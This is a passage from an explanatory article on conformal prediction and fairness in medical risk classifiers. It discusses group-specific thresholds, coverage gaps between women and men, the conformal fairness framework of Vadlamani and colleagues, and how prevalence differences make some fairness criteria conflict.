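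To find the cut-off for low risk, a hospital tries a series of cut-offs on local patients with confirmed diagnoses. For each one, it calculates an upper confidence limit for the share of patients below the cut-off who are sick, and it accepts only cut-offs where this limit meets the target. If none of the patients below a cut-off is sick, 59 of them are enough to show with 95% confidence that the share is under 5%. Showing that it is under 1% takes 299 patients.

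A guarantee on predictive value limits the share of patients called low-risk who are actually sick, which is what a doctor needs to know before sending one home. But the guarantee depends heavily on prevalence. If 2% of women are sick, the hospital could call every woman low-risk and still meet a 5% limit, while missing all 20 sick women in every 1,000. Even a 1% limit would allow it to miss nine of them. Guaranteeing the same predictive value for women and men could therefore make detection far worse for the sex in which the disease is less common.

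### Can different groups have different error levels?

One might also choose different error levels for different groups if some errors do more harm than others. Vovk gives this reason for varying the level, though his example concerns labels. Classifying genuine email as spam usually does much more harm than classifying spam as genuine email, so a filter should make that error less often. The medical equivalent is to set a lower error level for the sick than for the healthy when a missed disease is worse than a false alarm.

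It is harder to justify different coverage levels by sex or age. Age can affect how harmful an error is. A false suspicion may lead to an invasive test that is riskier for a frail 85-year-old, and a missed disease may shorten a 40-year-old's life by more years. But frailty varies widely among 85-year-olds, and a clinic can assess it directly. Each of these reasons also concerns only one kind of error, so they support different levels for combinations of age and diagnosis, not lower overall coverage for older people. It is difficult to think of a comparable reason for sex that applies to most diseases.

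It is a poor reason to set a higher error level for a group that its patients are harder to predict, because the patients for whom the classifier is already least accurate would then get the least protection.

Using sex to set a threshold differs from using it to lower a standard. Romano and colleagues acknowledge that the law sometimes forbids decision-makers from using attributes such as sex, but argue that ignoring them can be unfair. They cite risk scores for criminal reoffending. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so scores that ignore sex can overstate women's risk, and Wisconsin has adopted separate tools for this reason. Separate thresholds similarly take sex into account so that women and men get the same coverage.

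### Several aims in one framework

*A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) lets a developer choose among several aims. Each is a standard fairness criterion for ordinary classifiers, with "the classifier predicts disease" replaced by "the set contains 'disease'". The developer also chooses the largest acceptable gap between groups, such as 5 percentage points.

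The algorithm starts from the ordinary conformal threshold and considers higher ones. For each, it estimates the gap in coverage between groups from the calibration patients, with a margin for small groups, and it picks the lowest threshold at which the gap is acceptable. Overall coverage stays at or above its target because the threshold never falls below the ordinary one. The algorithm needs to know each calibration patient's group but not a new patient's. A regulator could use the same calculation to audit an existing system. *FedCF* (2025), which builds on the framework, states that it limits the gap in coverage and does not aim for equal coverage.

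Closing a gap this way makes the prediction sets larger. Vadlamani and colleagues predicted which of four income brackets Americans fell into and applied the four-fifths rule from American employment guidelines, which requires one group's rate to be at least 80% of another's. With the score used in the examples here, the lowest ratio between racial groups rose from 0.36 to 0.80, and the average set grew from 2.1 to 2.7 labels.

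### Which aims conflict when prevalence differs

Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 women and 200 of 1,000 men are sick. In both sexes, 90% of the sick have "disease" in their prediction set. Among the healthy, 80% get only "healthy", 10% get both labels and 10% get only "disease".

| Aim | What should be equal | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group coverage | share whose set contains the true diagnosis | 90% | 90% |
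| Equal opportunity | share of the sick with "disease" in their set | 90% | 90% |
| Predictive equality | share of the healthy with "disease" in their set | 20% | 20% |
| Demographic parity | share of everyone with "disease" in their set | 21% | 34% |
| Predictive parity | share who are sick among those with "disease" in their set | 8% | 53% |

The system includes "disease" in the sets of sick women and sick men at the same rate, and likewise for healthy women and healthy men, but it fails demographic parity and predictive parity. "Disease" is in the sets of 18 sick and 196 healthy women, compared with 180 sick and 160 healthy men. To achieve demographic parity by changing only the women's sets, the system would have to add "disease" to the sets of 126 more healthy women. One way to achieve predictive parity would be to reduce the number of healthy women with "disease" in their sets from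 196 to 16, but a realistic classifier could not do this without missing many sick women.

Demographic parity makes little sense for a disease that really is more common in one sex. Predictive parity is a more reasonable aim, but differences in prevalence limit it. Vadlamani and colleagues prove that a suitable threshold exists whenever the acceptable gap between groups is at least as large as the difference in prevalence, which is 18 percentage points here. They give no such guarantee for smaller gaps, and suggest instead comparing how much the sets raise the probability of disease above each group's prevalence.

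Equal group coverage and equal opportunity are compatible in the table only because coverage is 90% for both the sick and the healthy. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) concludes that equal coverage of groups is generally incompatible with equal coverage of people with the same outcome. If a hospital decides that a missed disease is worse than a false suspicion and raises coverage of the sick to 98% in both sexes, group coverage becomes 90.2% for women and 91.6% for men. Coverage has not fallen for anyone, and equalizing it between the sexes would mean undoing part of the improvement for sick men or giving women larger sets for no medical reason.

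Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured a conflict of this kind in their heart attack survey, using ordinary cut-offs on predicted risk. A separate cut-off for each sex reduced the gap in detection between women and men from 12.8 to 1.3 percentage points, and the gap in false alarms from 14.1 to 0.7. But the gap in predictive value widened from 3.8 to 7.0 points. For a screening test whose positive results lead only to further examination, the wider gap seems acceptable because the test finds more of the women who have had a heart attack. The gap in predictive value would matter more if a positive result led directly to a risky treatment.
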